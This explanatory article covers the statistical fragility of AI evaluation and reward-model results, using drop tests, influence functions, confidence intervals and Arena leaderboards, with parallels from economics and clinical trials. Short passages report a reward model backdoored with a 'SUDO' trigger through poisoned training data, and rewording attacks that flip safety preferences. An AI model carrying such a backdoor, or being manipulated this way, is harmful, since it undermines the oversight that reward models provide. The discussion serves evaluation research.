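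Even a reward model with a solid benchmark lead may not train a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 reward models. One that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 produced a chatbot that averaged 60.2 on other tests, while one that scored 68.7 produced a chatbot that averaged 59.8. A third scored 72.9, but its chatbot averaged only 54.5, apparently because the reward model was built from a different language model than the chatbot was. Benchmark scores predict results better when the reward model only picks among 16 finished drafts, with a correlation of 0.87.

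### Why removing training preferences is harder

An evaluator who removes a test item only has to recalculate an average, because the other answers don't change. But removing a training preference can change the reward model's score for any response, so the developer has to retrain the model without that preference to find the exact effect. If both models in the comparison learned from it, both need retraining.

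Searching thousands of subsets this way is unaffordable, so researchers estimate each preference's effect with influence scores. These work well for Bradley-Terry rankings of a few dozen models. There the loss normally has a single lowest point, and refitting takes seconds. Neural networks lack these advantages:

- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its lowest point, and different runs end in different places. The influence formula assumes a single, well-defined minimum.
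- The matrix of second derivatives is too large to invert. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, worked with 42 million adjustable values and only 15,000 preferences. They had to approximate the inverse and compress the gradients.
- Nobody can afford to compare the approximation with the exact influence scores in a large model. Min and colleagues cite a worst-case error bound that grows with the square of a layer's size, though the actual error may be much smaller.
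- Accuracy moves in jumps, when a wrong response overtakes the correct one, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Researchers calculate influence on a smooth loss instead, and a removal that raises the loss may leave the accuracy unchanged.

Retraining is the right test for a claim about a dataset or a training method. It provides little evidence about whether one released model is better than another, because a new training run produces a different model.

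### Measuring the noise between training runs

Training the same reward model twice gives different results, because chance affects the starting values and the order of the data. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models in which both members share a base model, data and training settings. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9.

These two pairs suggest a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between runs, though two pairs are too few for a precise estimate. With that much noise, showing that removing some preferences lowered a model's score by half a point would take around 15 runs that include those preferences and 15 that leave them out. Searching for the most damaging removal makes the problem worse, because the search keeps only the worst result. If a developer tried 20 harmless removals with one training run each, the lowest score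 would be about 1.3 points below average by chance. Checking any apparent reversal therefore requires new training runs with fresh random seeds, and random removals of the same size for comparison.

The usual error bars don't include variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, varied only the seed and found that this variation was roughly twice the sampling error researchers normally quote. The paper concludes that the team had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

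*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data gave different scores to the same responses, including on safety prompts. The variance ranged from 3 to 14. This probably overstates the disagreement that matters, because adding the same amount to all of a model's scores doesn't change its preferences. The relevant measure is how much the models differ in accuracy, or in the gap between their scores for the correct response and its rivals.

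One real removal of training data appears to have changed the order of some models. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 preference pairs, about 6% of its data, because they overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench. After the removal, the RewardBench 2 score of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model fell from 75.8 to 75.3, putting it below two rivals that scored 75.5 and 75.4. Its safety score rose from 94.2% to 96.9%. But the half-point drop in overall score is within the noise between runs, and Skywork chose the pairs for their overlap with the test, not for their effect on the ranking.

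### Experiments on influential and mislabelled preferences

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the preferences used to align language models are noisy. The direction of the errors in these preferences matters as well as their number, as with errors in test labels.

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can find wrong labels. They took 15,000 preferences about helpfulness from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a separate test, they flipped 4.17% to favour flattering ones. They then trained a reward model and used influence scores to find the preferences that most harmed its performance on a clean validation set. On their main measure, a perfect detector would score 1 and random guessing would score 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared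 with about 0.6 for other methods that rank the data.

People also reviewed the original labels and judged 47 of the 100 most harmful-looking preferences to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This suggests that a list of influential preferences is a good place to look for errors, although 38 of those 100 harmful-looking preferences were labelled correctly. The study did not compare competing reward models, so it could not test whether such a comparison would reverse.

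In another of their experiments, a simulated labeller used influence scores to move closer to an expert's standards. Agreement with the expert's labels rose by 15.8%, but the resulting reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. In this case, a large change in the labels made a fairly small difference to the model.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* is closer to a drop test, because the researchers removed preferences and retrained the model. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the 10% of preferences that looked most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, a gain that wasn't statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

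Removing the most helpful preferences had a much larger effect. The researchers identified these preferences with influence scores and with gradient similarity, a simpler method that does not use the matrix of second derivatives. Removing the top 30% by influence lowered accuracy to roughly 56%, and removing the top 30% by gradient similarity lowered it to 50%, no better than guessing.

The two methods largely agreed on which preferences were most harmful but hardly agreed on which were most helpful. This is a problem for drop tests, because a search has to remove the preferences that most help a leading model to overturn its advantage. The cruder method gave better results, so a failed search with influence scores would be weak evidence of robustness. The study tested only one reward model and a very large removal, and it didn't reverse a comparison between models.

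Malik and colleagues also trained some reward models on flipped preferences to test the effect of label noise. With one set of training settings, the score fell from about 60 to 6.1, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score that far below chance only by learning the reversed preferences. The experiment shows what happens when labels are all wrong in the same direction, but it doesn't test the effect of removing a small amount of data or reverse a comparison between competing models.

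### Small changes to the responses

A reward model's preference can also flip when someone rewords the responses without changing their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) tested four reward models on safety and truthfulness. In one test, GPT-4o replaced the words that most affected a model's score with close equivalents, and repeated this until the preference flipped. In another, the researchers gave the better response a warning that it might be harmful, and gave the worse one a sentence calling it helpful and safe.

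Both changes made the models prefer responses they had previously ranked lower. One of the four, Beaver-7B, was vulnerable even though it had been trained specifically for safety. The added warnings are a less convincing test than the rewording, because a person might also take a warning as information about the response.

The study reports no reversal in the order of the models, and its design makes one hard to detect. It used only pairs that a model had first ranked correctly, so the changes could only lower that model's accuracy. The rewording was also tailored to each model, so the models weren't all given the same responses. Testing for a reversal would require giving all of them the same reworded responses.

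The fourth reward model was trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned, so adding the word "SUDO" to a prompt could reverse the model's preferences. A search for influential training data could easily miss those examples if it measured their effect only on ordinary prompts, which don't contain the trigger. Min and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their length test, where their detection score fell from 0.8 to 0.62 when they took the validation set from a different dataset.

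## How the drop test differs from confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A confidence interval describes how much a result would vary if the evaluation were repeated on new random samples of items. The bootstrap estimates that variation from the existing data. An analyst draws N items from the original N, allowing repeats, recalculates the result, and does this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these results is the 95% confidence interval. A drop test measures how far removing deliberately chosen data can move the result on the existing dataset, and involves no random sampling.

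The drop test and a confidence interval can disagree in either direction. In the example with 400 harmful prompts, model A's harmful rate is 2.25 points higher than B's, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 5.1 points. Chance could easily explain that gap, yet removing any 1% of the prompts would not reverse it. Gringras's ReAct result is statistically significant, but removing under 0.8% of the responses can reverse it. Much of the contrast comes from the sizes of the two datasets, 400 prompts and about 15,000 responses.

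### Signal, noise and shape

Broderick and colleagues show that both tests compare the same ratio with different limits. They describe a result with three numbers.

- The *signal*, Δ, is the change that would reverse the conclusion. For a claim about which of two rates is higher, it is the gap between them.
- The *noise*, σ, measures the spread of the influence scores ψ_n. Its square is N times the sum of the squared scores.
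- The *shape*, T, is the sum of the largest influence scores, up to the share of data the test may remove, divided by σ.

The standard error is σ/√N, which gives two conditions:

not significant at the 95% level when Δ/σ ≤ 1.96/√N

fragile when Δ/σ ≤ T

The second condition is AMIP's rule in another form, so it depends on the same straight-line approximation.

For the 400 prompts, the signal is 0.0225 and the noise is 0.295, a ratio of 0.076. The gap is not statistically significant, because significance requires a ratio above 1.96/√400, or 0.098. For a 1% removal (four prompts), the shape is 0.033, which is below the signal-to-noise ratio, so the conclusion does not change. For a 2.5% removal, the shape rises to 0.083, which is enough to reverse the conclusion.

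As N grows, 1.96/√N shrinks towards zero, while the shape normally settles at a fixed value. More data of the same kind will therefore eventually make any real difference significant, without making a small one robust. Broderick and colleagues conclude that an analyst with a fragile result needs a different question or different data. Cleaning the data won't necessarily help. In their simulation of 5,000 points, the linear model was exactly right and there were no outliers, but when the noise was high enough, removing less than 1% of the points was still predicted to reverse the result.

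### The sample size at which removal becomes the stricter test

The shape cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)), where α is the share removed. It reaches that limit when the removed points all share one influence value and the remaining points all share another. For a 1% removal, the limit is 0.0995. A result that is significant at the 95% level has a ratio above 1.96/√N, which is itself above 0.0995 when N is less than about 390. Removing 1% of a dataset that small therefore can't reverse a significant result.

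Most data are well below the limit, which raises the threshold. Broderick and colleagues calculated the shape for influence scores from a normal distribution and from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers. The yes/no rows below are calculations for two models with nearly equal rates, for which the shape is about α/√d, where d is the share of items on which the models got different verdicts.

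| Influence scores | Shape for a 1% removal | Removal is the stricter test above |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 0.0995 | 390 points |
| Yes/no verdicts, models differ on 10% of items | 0.032 | 3,800 |
| Normal distribution | 0.0266 | 5,400 |
| Yes/no verdicts, models differ on 30% of items | 0.018 | 11,500 |
| Cauchy distribution | 0.0022 | About 800,000 |

Outliers lower the shape because they raise the noise even more than they raise the sum of the largest scores. A result with extreme outliers therefore also tends to have a wide confidence interval.

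The threshold of 390 is the sample size at which 1% of the data is about four points, roughly the fewest removals that can reverse a result at z = 1.96. More generally, writing α as k/N in the formula for the limit shows that reversing a result z standard errors from zero takes at least about z² removals, as long as that is a small share of the data. For z = 5, the minimum is about 25. A reader can therefore work out a rough minimum drop count for a published result from its z alone.

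Many safety benchmarks have a few hundred items, and a 1% drop test removes only three items from a benchmark of 300. On a benchmark that small, the test can't reverse any lead that a correct confidence interval supports, and many leads that the interval doesn't support will survive the test. Even on the largest of the eight benchmarks that Rivera and colleagues studied, with 1,318 items, removing 1% could reverse a significant difference only if the two models differed on fewer than about 3% of the items.

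Being "robust to removing 1%" is therefore weak evidence that a small benchmark's result is reliable, and evaluators should check the confidence interval first. For the 400 prompts, a significant result would need the 35 prompts that distinguish the models to split at least 24 to 11. The drop count would then be 14, or 3.5%. For the drop test to add information at this size, an evaluator has to allow removals of several per cent or use the test mainly to find items worth reading.

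These thresholds assume that the straight-line approximation holds. It does for yes/no verdicts, but it can fail badly in regressions with a few extreme points. In the earlier invented dataset of 102 points, two of which lie far from the rest, the slope is about 140 standard errors above zero by the formula used here, yet removing those two points makes it negative.

### Findings of no significant difference

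Removing 1% of the data can also reverse a finding that two models don't differ significantly, and with enough data it always will. The estimate needs to move by at most 1.96 standard errors to become significant. That distance shrinks as N grows, but the shift that removing 1% can produce does not.

Suppose two models pass equally many of 500 items, with 15 items passed only by the first model and 15 only by the second. Removing nine items (1.8%) can make one model significantly better. With 50,000 items and 1,500 passed only by each model, removing 106 items (0.2%) is enough. A developer who reports "no significant change" in a new model's harmful responses on a very large test is therefore making a fragile claim, even if the test was careful. A claim that the change is smaller than a margin set in advance doesn't have this problem, because the margin doesn't shrink as the test grows.

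### Were the Chatbot Arena leaders simply tied?

In the best-known result of a drop test, removing two votes reversed the order of the two GPT-4 models at the top of Chatbot Arena. An obvious objection is that if the models were statistically tied, nobody should have claimed that either was better, and the reversal adds nothing to what the error bars already showed.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the top two models were nearly tied. They removed a random 1% of the votes, refitted the ranking, and repeated this 100 times. The leader kept first place in 77% of the trials, and in 97% when they removed only 0.1%. Removing 1% at random moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that survives 77% of the time must have a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors. A bootstrap would put it ahead of the runner-up in about 53% of resamples.

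On the other eight datasets, the leader stayed ahead after every random removal of 1% of the data. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because a lead of a quarter of a standard error would survive 99% of such removals, while about 40% of bootstrap resamples would reverse it.

The platform's own leaderboards now make ties visible. Arena, the company formerly called LMArena, publishes two figures for each model. The *raw rank* is the position of its score. The *rank spread* runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow:

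best rank = 1 + the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule is more cautious than comparing the two intervals directly. Suppose three models have intervals of 1490 to 1510, 1470 to 1500 and 1465 to 1485, which give rank spreads of 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. The first and third models count as tied because both could rank second, even though their intervals don't overlap.

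A reader who looked at the spreads would not have been misled about the two GPT-4 models. But one can also apply the drop test to conclusions that already allow for uncertainty, as Huang and colleagues did.

### Rankings that allow for uncertainty

They used bootstrap intervals to give each model its best possible rank, so several models could share first place. They then looked for removals that changed which models were ranked first.

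| Data | Judge | Removals, ranking by score | Removals, ranking by interval | Share, ranking by interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 29 | 0.05% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 25 | 0.10% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 75 | 0.15% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 125 | 0.42% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 | 160 | 1.5% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 40 | See below |
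| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 92 | 2.7% |

Allowing for uncertainty raised the number of votes that must be dropped to change the result on Chatbot Arena from two to 29, still only about 0.05% of the 57,477 votes. On Search Arena it lowered the number from 61 to 25, because any model joining or leaving the top group counts as a change. A model whose interval ends just below the leader's can join the group after a small change in scores, whereas a runner-up has to close the whole gap to take first place.

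The paper's entry for MT-bench with a language model as judge lists 4.00% beside 40 of 2,400 votes, but 40 is 1.67% of 2,400, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The WebDev Arena counts also conflict. Under the interval ranking, one model was alone at the top, and another joined it only after 160 removals. But if 18 removals are enough to put the runner-up ahead, the old leader is no longer alone at the top, so 18 should be enough by either criterion. The 160 is close to the 179 removals that Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed, so the true count for WebDev Arena is less certain than either paper suggests.

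These results only partly answer the objection. On Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, the removal brought a new model into the top group, so it erased a significant difference but did not reverse any order. When a leaderboard has dozens of models, one will often be close to the edge of the top group.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test. They took two neighbouring models on each leaderboard and asked how many votes they had to remove before the lower-ranked model was significantly ahead, with its whole interval above the other's.

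| Data | Neighbouring ranks | Removals to reverse the order | Removals to reverse it significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 22 and 23 | 2 | 19 (0.03%) |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 31 and 32 | 1 | 31 (0.06%) |
| Vision Arena | 14 and 15 | 4 | 43 (0.14%) |
| NBA basketball | 8 and 9 | 2 | 46 (0.04%) |
| MT-bench, experts | 2 and 3 | 13 | 62 (1.85%) |
| WebDev Arena | 12 and 13 | 3 | 342 (3.26%) |
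| ATP tennis | 8 and 9 | 1 | None found up to 5% |

Meeting the stricter criterion took 13 times as many changes on average, counting removed, reversed and added votes. For removals alone, the increase ranged from about 5-fold to 114-fold. Removing 19 chosen votes out of 57,477 gave the trailing model an apparently significant lead, which shows that a confidence interval calculated after selective removal can be badly misleading. The table doesn't show that anyone could overturn a clear lead this way, because these pairs were nearly level before the changes and most were far from first place.

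Collecting more votes would break the tie without making the result robust, which is the best reply to the objection. On an idealised leaderboard of 64 nearly equal models, a leader that wins 50.25% of its matches against the runner-up needs about 9.7 million votes before its lead becomes statistically significant. The two models would then no longer be statistically tied, but removing about 770 of those votes (0.008%) would still reverse their order.

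Whether that matters depends on how the votes were collected. A confidence interval assumes that the votes are independent random draws from the population of interest. Huang and colleagues point out that the same or similar people may vote many times and choose their own prompts. They also note in their keynote abstract that the tasks typically aren't a perfect random sample of future tasks. A shift of 0.008% in the mix of votes is far too small to rule out. The objection is correct about the two-vote result, which shows little beyond the tie, but it doesn't apply to small leads that become statistically significant only because the dataset is huge.

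### Clustered data and small samples

The comparison so far assumes a correct confidence interval, and in AI evaluations it often isn't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic methods. One is to compare two models on the same items through their item-by-item differences. For the 400 prompts, this gives a z of 1.53, whereas treating the two rates as unrelated gives 1.12. The gain is larger when the models find the same items hard. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but this appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

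The other method handles clustered data, such as several questions about one text. It adds up the influence scores within each cluster, squares each total, and takes the square root of the sum of the squares to get the standard error. If the items in a cluster tend to err in the same direction, their scores add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. A drop test uses the same cluster totals when it removes whole raters or scenarios.

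Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models on three general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Source of the clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

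If accounting for clusters makes the standard error 3.05 times as large, a result that seemed to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is only 0.64 away. Safety benchmarks have such clusters when they reword one harmful request many times or run one scenario repeatedly. The bootstrap also needs to account for them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models on paraphrased questions, resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

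If removing a single scenario or rater reverses an equally weighted average, the average can be at most 1.41 clustered standard errors from zero, so a confidence interval that correctly accounts for clustering would include zero. When one scenario can reverse a "significant" result, there is reason to suspect that the analyst treated every run as independent.

The two invented patterns for the Gray Swan tracker illustrate this. In the concentrated pattern, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is 0.9 clustered standard errors, and one removal reverses it. In the spread-out pattern, the lead is about 4.5 clustered standard errors, and reversing it takes 17 removals.

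Small samples cause a separate problem. The usual interval formula assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem justifies when there are many independent values. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, and the clustered version of the formula fell short of its stated coverage with small samples.

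The problem is most obvious when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. A model that responds safely to all 300 harmful prompts gets an interval of zero width, as if its true failure rate were known to be zero. The bootstrap and drop tests don't help, because neither resampling nor dropping safe responses can introduce a harmful one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. With no failures in 300, the upper limits on the failure rate are about 1.3% for the Wilson interval and 1.2% for the Bayesian one. For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods, which can model the clusters directly.

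Newer work suggests that these corrections matter in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published result would need to be 3.3 to 4.9 reported standard errors from zero to be statistically significant.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes clustered standard errors and corrects for testing many pairs at once. Without this correction, about 100 of the 2,016 pairs on a 64-model leaderboard would look significant by chance if all the models were equally good. The library can also estimate how many items an evaluation needs. In the running example, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.25 points requires roughly 1,350 prompts, over three times as many as HarmBench has.

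### Is the influence larger than chance would produce?

Neither a confidence interval nor a drop test shows whether the influential points are unusual. The formal test in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, from October 2025, is designed to do so. It works as follows:

1. Choose the influential set and calculate exactly how much its removal changes the estimate.
2. Set those points aside and divide the rest of the data into blocks.
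3. Search each block for its own most influential set and record the effect of removing it.
4. Fit an extreme-value distribution, which describes how large the maximum of many random quantities tends to be, and adjust it for the size of the full dataset.
5. Calculate the probability of an effect at least as large as the one in step 1.

The choice of distribution depends on the data. If the values have heavy tails and the set is small, very large influences are fairly common even without errors, so the test uses a higher threshold for calling an influence excessive.

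In a dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, removing six shrank the estimated effect of crime on house prices from −0.108 to −0.035 and made it statistically insignificant. By the test, their influence was excessive (p = 0.001). In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 changed the coefficient for one racial category from −0.041 to a significant +0.112, but this change was within the range expected by chance. Removing a smaller set of 17 students only shrank the coefficient to −0.022, yet that set's influence was excessive (p = 0.019).

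Whether removing a few points reverses a conclusion is therefore a separate question from whether those points have excessive influence. If the conclusion reverses but the points don't have excessive influence, the most likely reason is that the effect was small compared with the noise, and looking for bad data may turn up nothing. Points with excessive influence are worth examining closely whether or not removing them reverses the conclusion.

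The test covers only linear regression, so it could apply to graded harm scores but not directly to Bradley-Terry rankings. It would also be of little use for comparing two models on yes/no verdicts, because all 22 prompts on which only model A failed have the same influence and none can stand out. For rankings, an evaluator could instead try simulating many sets of votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, running the same search on each, and comparing the resulting drop counts with the count from the real votes.

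### Which tool answers which question

| Question | Tool |
|---|---|
| How much would the result vary with another random sample of items? | Confidence interval or bootstrap, by cluster if the data have clusters |
| How high could the failure rate be after a test with few failures or none? | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
| Which positions on a leaderboard could a model really hold? | Rank spread |
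| Could removing a small, chosen part of the data reverse the result? | Drop test |
| Could such a removal make the rival significantly better? | Drop test that requires separate intervals |
| Would losing a random part of the data change the result? | Random deletion, though a bootstrap is a stricter check |
| Are the influential points more influential than chance would produce? | Test of excessive influence, for linear regression |
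| Would another judge, question format or scaffold change the result? | None of these; the evaluator has to rescore the responses or rerun the evaluation |

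## What reversals in economics, medicine and biology have shown

Researchers in economics, medicine and biology have tested how easily published findings reverse. Some of those findings had already influenced policy or treatment, and a few are old enough that later studies have confirmed or contradicted them.

### One household in a trial of 16,561

Microcredit programmes offer small loans to poor people, often to start or expand a business. Broderick and colleagues reanalysed seven randomised trials of wider access to microcredit, each in a different country. In the largest, in Mexico, households with better access earned $4.55 less in business profit per fortnight than other households, adjusted for local prices. The standard error was $5.88, so the effect was not significant, as the original study had found.

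Removing one of the 16,561 households changed the estimate to +0.40. Removing 15 changed it to +7.03 (standard error 2.55), a significant effect in the opposite direction. The table shows how many households Broderick and colleagues had to remove in each trial.

| Country | Estimate (standard error) | To change the sign | To make the estimate significant | To make the opposite sign significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
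| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 (1.17%) | 1 (0.08%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 (0.03%) | 45 (1.45%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 (0.09%) | 1 (0.01%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 2 (0.21%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 (0.20%) | 2 (0.04%) | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 4 (0.36%) | 58 (5.21%) |

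None of the seven original estimates was statistically significant, so none had established whether the effect was positive or negative. The 95% interval for Mexico ran from about −16.1 to 7.0, which already included gains almost as large as the new estimate of 7.03. The new estimate is significant mainly because its standard error is less than half the original. With the original standard error, it would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

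The one household whose removal changed the sign of the estimated effect in Mexico must have had an extreme profit or loss, because removing it also lowered the squared standard error by 71%. In Ethiopia, removing one household lowered the squared standard error by 90%. In both trials, the confidence interval was wide enough to include both positive and negative effects before any household was removed.

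In a large enough sample, removing a small share of the data can always overturn a finding of "no significant effect". The estimate never has to move by more than 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1% of the data moves an estimate by about 0.8 standard errors in a sample of 1,000, 3.4 in a sample the size of the Mexican trial and 8.4 in a sample of 100,000.

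Removing a small share of households can also reverse results for outcomes that vary much less than profits, such as spending on "temptation goods" like alcohol and cigarettes. The Indian trial found that households with better access to microcredit spent significantly less on these goods. Removing eight households (0.12%) brought that result to the edge of significance, and removing 41 (0.60%) reversed its sign.

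A more elaborate model was still sensitive to removing a few households. Broderick and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that allowed for extreme profits to the combined data from all seven trials, which covered about 35,000 households. They estimated a significant increase in the size of positive profits. Removing nine households made the increase non-significant, and removing 74 reversed it.

The same model produced their clearest failure of AMIP. They searched for the 0.5% of households whose removal would most reduce the estimated variation in microcredit's effect between countries, but when they refit the model without those households, the estimated variation increased.

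### Medicaid and cash transfers

The Oregon Medicaid study is a better test than the microcredit trials because its results looked precise. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery among 90,000 people who wanted to join Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A year later, winners reported better health than losers on seven measures, mostly with p-values well below 0.01.

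Broderick and colleagues compared winners with losers among 23,741 survey respondents. Removing between 0.3% and 1.2% of the respondents reversed the sign of each of the seven effects. For five of them, removing 1% or less produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The effect on one measure, healthy days in the past month, lost its significance after 11 removals (0.05%).

Progresa, a Mexican programme, gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages. An earlier study found that consumption rose among these households and among their better-off neighbours, who received no cash. The table shows both results for the two survey rounds the original researchers relied on.

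| Households | Survey round | Estimate (standard error) | Removals to lose significance | Removals to change the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | First | 27.9 (5.8) | 146 (1.5%) | 345 (3.6%) |
| Poor | Second | 33.9 (4.5) | 435 (4.1%) | 697 (6.6%) |
| Better-off | First | 22.9 (10.0) | 3 (0.08%) | 21 (0.55%) |
| Better-off | Second | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |

The effect on poor households in the second round is the most robust result in these economics studies. Making it significant in the opposite direction required removing 9.4% of the data. Broderick and colleagues describe some of their results as robust to removing 5% or even 10%, although a more thorough search than AMIP might find smaller sets that would change them.

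The results for better-off households were fragile even though the original researchers had dropped those with the highest consumption to guard against outliers. But both estimates were only about 2.3 standard errors from zero, so a shift of a third of a standard error was enough to make them non-significant. An ordinary confidence interval already shows how close they were to the significance threshold.

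The drop test can still distinguish between results with similar significance. Oregon's most robust health effect and Progresa's first-round effect on poor households are both about five standard errors from zero. Dropping 1.2% of the data reversed the Oregon result, while reversing the Progresa result required dropping 3.6%. Part of the difference comes from sample size, since the Oregon data have about two and a half times as many observations.

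### Single cells and lists of genes

Biologists often compare gene activity in healthy and diseased tissue to learn how a disease works. They measure thousands of genes in each cell, estimate how much each gene's activity differs between the two groups, and test whether the difference is significant. They then look for *gene sets*, groups of genes with a shared function, that are unusually common among the affected genes. They typically present the ten highest-ranked gene sets as their main result.

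In *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick tested a published dataset of goblet cells, which produce mucus in the gut. The cells came from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel inflammation. The researchers looked for small groups of cells whose removal would change the sign or significance of a gene's result, or greatly change its size.

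Removing less than 1% of the cells was enough to change the results for thousands of genes, and removing a single cell was enough for hundreds. Each gene has its own set of influential cells, so these totals don't mean that one removal would change thousands of results at once. When researchers test thousands of genes, many results will also fall close to the significance threshold by chance.

The changes to the gene-set rankings are more worrying, because one might expect errors in individual genes to cancel out. The researchers ranked gene sets separately for genes more active in the disease and genes less active in it. Removing one cell replaced two or three of the top ten gene sets. Removing less than 1% of cells changed at least half of the top ten for the more active genes, and removing less than 2% did the same for the less active ones.

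Cells from the same person resemble each other, and according to the paper, treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It would therefore make sense to also test removing all the cells from one person.

### The fragility index in clinical trials

Medicine has its own measure, the *fragility index*, which is older and far more widely used than AMIP. Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014), in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, defined it as the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to become non-significant. To calculate it, researchers take the group with fewer events (deaths or heart attacks, for example), change one patient in it from no event to an event, and recalculate the p-value. They repeat this until the p-value is 0.05 or above, and the index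 is the number of patients changed.

Walsh and colleagues give an example with two invented trials, both with p = 0.02. In the first, 1 of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, compared with 9 of 100 on a placebo. One more heart attack in the drug group raises the p-value to 0.06, so the fragility index is 1. In the second, 200 of 4,000 patients on the drug have a heart attack, compared with 250 of 4,000 on the placebo, and one more heart attack barely changes the p-value. The same procedure gives the second trial an index of about 9.

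The second trial looks more robust when the index is given as a count, but less robust when it is given as a share of all patients (0.1%, compared with 0.5% in the first trial). Drop counts and drop fractions can disagree in the same way, so a report should give both.

The fragility index changes patients' outcomes rather than removing patients, as a drop test would, so it corresponds to changing labels in an AI evaluation. In the smaller trial, changing one outcome makes the result non-significant. Getting there by removing patients means removing three, all placebo patients who had heart attacks.

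Walsh and colleagues calculated the index for 399 trials with significant results in five leading medical journals. The median was 8, and a quarter had an index of 3 or less. Holek, Bdair and colleagues (2020) combined 24 later reviews in *Fragility of clinical trials across research fields* and found a lower value, a mean of 4. Large effects in large trials can produce much higher values. In *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*, the median was 2.5 for drug trials and 119 for vaccine trials.

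Supporters often compare the index with the number of patients who left a trial before researchers could record their outcomes. In Walsh and colleagues' review, this number exceeded the index in 53% of the 306 trials that clearly reported it. But the missing patients could undo a result only if enough of them were in the group with fewer events and had the event themselves. Counting only the missing patients in that group lowers the figure to 43%, and most of those patients probably had no event.

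### Does the index add anything to the p-value?

The main criticism of the fragility index is that it largely restates the p-value and the sample size. Walsh and colleagues' own results show the pattern:

| Trials with | Median fragility index |
|---|---|
| p between 0.01 and 0.05 | 3 |
| p between 0.001 and 0.01 | 11 |
| p below 0.001 | 26 |
| Up to 286 patients | 4 |
| More than 2,522 patients | 14 |

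Condon, Sexton and colleagues (2020), in *The weakness of fragility index exposed*, examined 43 trials behind guidelines for treating severe brain injury. After they excluded two very large studies, the index had a correlation of −0.83 with the logarithm of the p-value. They also simulated trials that observed exactly the effect they had been designed to detect. With an 80% chance of detecting that effect, a common target, the median index was 4. (They designed the trials for a one-sided test but calculated the index with a stricter two-sided one, which lowers it somewhat.)

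A trial of ordinary size that goes as planned should have a fragility index of about 4. Researchers usually recruit only as many patients as they need to detect an effect, so significant results will often be close to the significance threshold. Low indices therefore mostly reflect how researchers choose sample sizes, and are weak grounds for calling most of medicine fragile.

But Condon and colleagues found that trials with the same p-value can have very different fragility indices, as Walsh and colleagues' two invented trials do. The difference comes from the number of patients and events, which the trial report already gives.

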